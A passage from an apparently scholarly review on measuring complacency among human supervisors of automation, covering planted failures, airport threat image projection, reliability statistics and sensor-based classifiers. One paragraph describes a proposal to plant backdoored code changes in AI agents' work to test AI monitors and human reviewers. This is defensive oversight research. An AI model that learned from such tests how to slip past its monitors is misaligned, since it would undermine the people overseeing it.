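Planting 100 failures would be an easy solution if it did not change the job. In the simple cost model of looking, with one failure every 10,000 seconds, the best interval between looks was about 45 seconds. The interval is proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the failure rate. If a researcher plants eight failures for every real one, the supervisor meets nine times as many, and the best interval for a machine that really failed so often would be

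$$\frac{45}{\sqrt{9}} = 15 \text{ seconds}.$$

The planted failures do no harm, so the real machine still needs checking only every 45 seconds. But supervisors who can't tell planted failures from real ones would be right to conclude that the machine is unreliable and to check it more often. They would then score very well on the test, but their extra checking might stop once failures were no longer planted. Anyone who kept checking every 45 seconds would score poorly, despite checking as often as the real machine requires.

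This problem is worst for the most reliable systems. In their 2017 review, Gouraud and colleagues mention operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours. One planted failure every 100 hours would make such a system seem 100,000 times less reliable than it is. Experiencing failures is also one of the best-supported remedies for complacency, so a test with many planted failures may remove the complacency it is supposed to measure.

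### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have planted false threats in X-ray images for years. Threat image projection adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it was a projection. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, so airports want the false threats to change how screeners work. That change would spoil a measurement of screeners' normal behaviour.

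In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many events it takes to get a stable score for each screener. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. Experts generally recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally more than 0.9, if someone could face consequences such as compulsory retraining.

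A reliability of 0.7 required 93 to 189 events per screener, depending on the half-year, and a reliability of 0.9 required 357 to 728. Screeners averaged about 345 events per half-year, and none reached the 728 required for a reliability of 0.9 in the last half-year. The required number of events rose because screeners' average score got closer to 100%, so their scores differed less.

The data followed a standard formula for the effect of making a test longer or shorter. If a test has reliability $r$, a test $k$ times as long has reliability

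$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

If 100 events give a reliability of 0.7, then ten events ($k = 0.1$) give about 0.19. Less than a fifth of the variation between people's scores on ten planted failures would reflect real differences between them. Reliability could be higher or lower for supervisors of automation, depending on how much they differ from one another.

The screeners' scores also predicted how well they found real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people recruited by the airport tried to smuggle prohibited items through security in their bags, and screeners found 79% of the items. A detection score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of passing a covert test by nearly 1.5, so a screener who scored one standard deviation above average would find about 85%. There is no evidence this good that any measure of complacency predicts performance.

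Threat projection did not measure complacency in the study, because the X-ray machines had no automatic explosive detection and so gave screeners no automated verdict to rely on. A low score could come from poor skill, tiredness or anything else that makes people miss threats. The system also provided no usable count of false alarms, so a screener could get a high score by pressing the button too readily.

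The choice of planted failures also affects the score. Screeners found more of the projected threats than of the real objects, and Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners judged about a third of projected images to be unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that visual flaws in the images could make the method less effective. Anyone who learns to spot these flaws can score well without getting better at finding bombs. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommend using a large and representative library of threats and allowing for how difficult each image is. Difficulty matters in software too. The share of hidden defects that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to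 75% in another, so two equally careful people could get very different scores if they received different tasks.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes using the method at AI companies by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work of their AI agents. The score would be the share of flaws that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers find. As a precedent, it cites US medical testing, where laboratories test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. It reports that nobody has yet run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the AI monitors flag.

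Such a test would show how well the whole arrangement works, but a missed flaw would not necessarily be the reviewers' fault, because they might never have seen it. The company would have to record which flaws reached them and what they then examined. Gan and Gan add that planted errors measure detection only of the kinds someone thought to plant.

### Scores over weeks of real work

If a measure of complacency is valid, someone who supervises the same machine for two ordinary weeks should get similar scores in both. If the machine then fails in front of them, their next score should show less complacency. Researchers could test both predictions by scoring people twice, staging a failure for half of them and scoring everyone again.

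It should be possible to do this without planting many failures, as long as the main score comes from checking. An employer could log every day how far each operator falls short of the standard, even if nothing goes wrong for months. Planted failures would then serve only to show that the shortfall matters. Suppose that 500 operators each get one planted failure a year, and that those with below-average shortfalls catch 80% of them while the rest catch 70%. With 250 people in each half, the standard error of the difference is

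$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{250} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{250}} \approx 0.038,$$

so the 10-point gap would be clear of chance, although each operator would have met only one planted failure. The result would support the measure but not a judgement about any operator who missed theirs. It would also matter how the employer used the log, because people who know that they are being scored on opening screens may open them without reading.

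### Why more sensors do not solve the problem

A classifier is a program that learns to sort cases into categories from labelled examples. To train one to detect complacency from gaze, behaviour and physiology together, someone must first decide which people in the examples were complacent.

If researchers use one of the ambiguous proxies to label drivers as complacent, the classifier learns to recognise the proxy. Suppose they label every driver who uses a phone as complacent. In the invented example about phones, only one phone user in three was complacent, so a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would be wrong about two-thirds of the drivers it classified as complacent. Testing it on new drivers labelled the same way would not expose the mistake, because its measured accuracy would still be 100%.

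Missed failures are no better as labels, because the classifier would learn whatever tends to come before a miss, including drooping eyelids, heavy traffic and inexperience. This could make a useful warning system, but it would predict misses from any cause, so it wouldn't measure complacency.

A classifier can also score well by detecting something irrelevant to supervision. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, heart and breathing measures did not distinguish the tasks in which people fixed a hidden defect from those in which they missed it, but arousal declined gradually over the session. If an experimenter put the tasks that people most often failed near the end, a classifier could appear to detect poor supervision when it was only detecting how late in the session a task came. Experimenters can prevent this by varying the order of the tasks.

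Extra sensors help only if different causes produce different signals and the labels distinguish those causes. The best source of such labels is an experiment that assigns the causes, like the one that independently varies reliability, time and competing work. Researchers could train the classifier to distinguish people who practiced with reliable automation from equally tired and busy people who practiced with unreliable automation, then test it on new people doing a different job. These labels would still be imperfect, because not everyone who practices with reliable automation becomes complacent. Researchers could improve them by including each person's responses to a break and to a staged failure.

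Dissanayake and colleagues recommend validating behavioural indicators against independent coding of people's reasoning about the task. This would avoid checking the indicators against the same signals they are based on, but human coders sometimes disagree too. In their study, a second researcher coded a sample of participants' messages and test code and agreed with the first in 75% of cases. Those codes described only what participants were trying to do, and coders would probably find it harder to agree on whether someone held an unjustified assumption.

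### What each method can be used for

The table grades the main methods against the eight requirements. "Yes" means at least one study has met the requirement reasonably well, "part" means the evidence is incomplete, and "?" means nobody seems to have tested it. Some of the grades are debatable.

| Method | Standard | Checking itself | Own baseline | Other causes | Belief | Prediction | Stable for individuals | Real use |
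|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures in a laboratory | No | No | Part | No | Part | ? | No | No |
| Gaze compared with an optimum | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Part | Part | ? | No |
| Secondary tasks | Part | No | Yes | No | No | ? | ? | Yes |
| Following advice after a first answer | Part | No | Yes | No | ? | ? | No | No |
| Checking against a list of necessary items | Yes | Yes | ? | Part | Yes | Part | ? | No |
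| Questionnaires | No | No | No | No | Part | Part | ? | No |
| Blinks, heart rate and breathing | No | No | Part | No | ? | Part | ? | Part |
| Planted threats at airports | Part | No | No | No | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verification method of Bahner and colleagues comes closest to a valid objective measure. Its main gaps are in scoring individuals and in everyday use. Software that already records what people open could help fill these gaps, at least in jobs where someone can list the necessary checks.

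A method can be useful without meeting all eight requirements, because different uses call for different evidence:

- Real-time warnings: gaze and eyelid measures are suitable, because the cause doesn't matter here. The warning should tell the driver to look up, not accuse them of trusting the car too much.
- Comparing designs: missed failures, gaze, secondary tasks and advice-taking scores can all show that people supervise one design better than another, provided that researchers assign the designs at random or have everyone use both. A designer may not need to know the cause to choose the better one, but will need to know it to improve the worse one.
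- Research on attitudes: questionnaires can help to explain differences between groups, but they are too weakly linked to actual monitoring to use in hiring or discipline.
- Scheduling breaks: signs of fatigue can suggest when someone needs a rest, preferably by comparison with that person's own normal readings.
- Findings about a person: a detailed log can show that someone checked less than a rule required, and several hundred planted failures can show that someone is poor at detecting them. No method in the table can show that a particular person was complacent.
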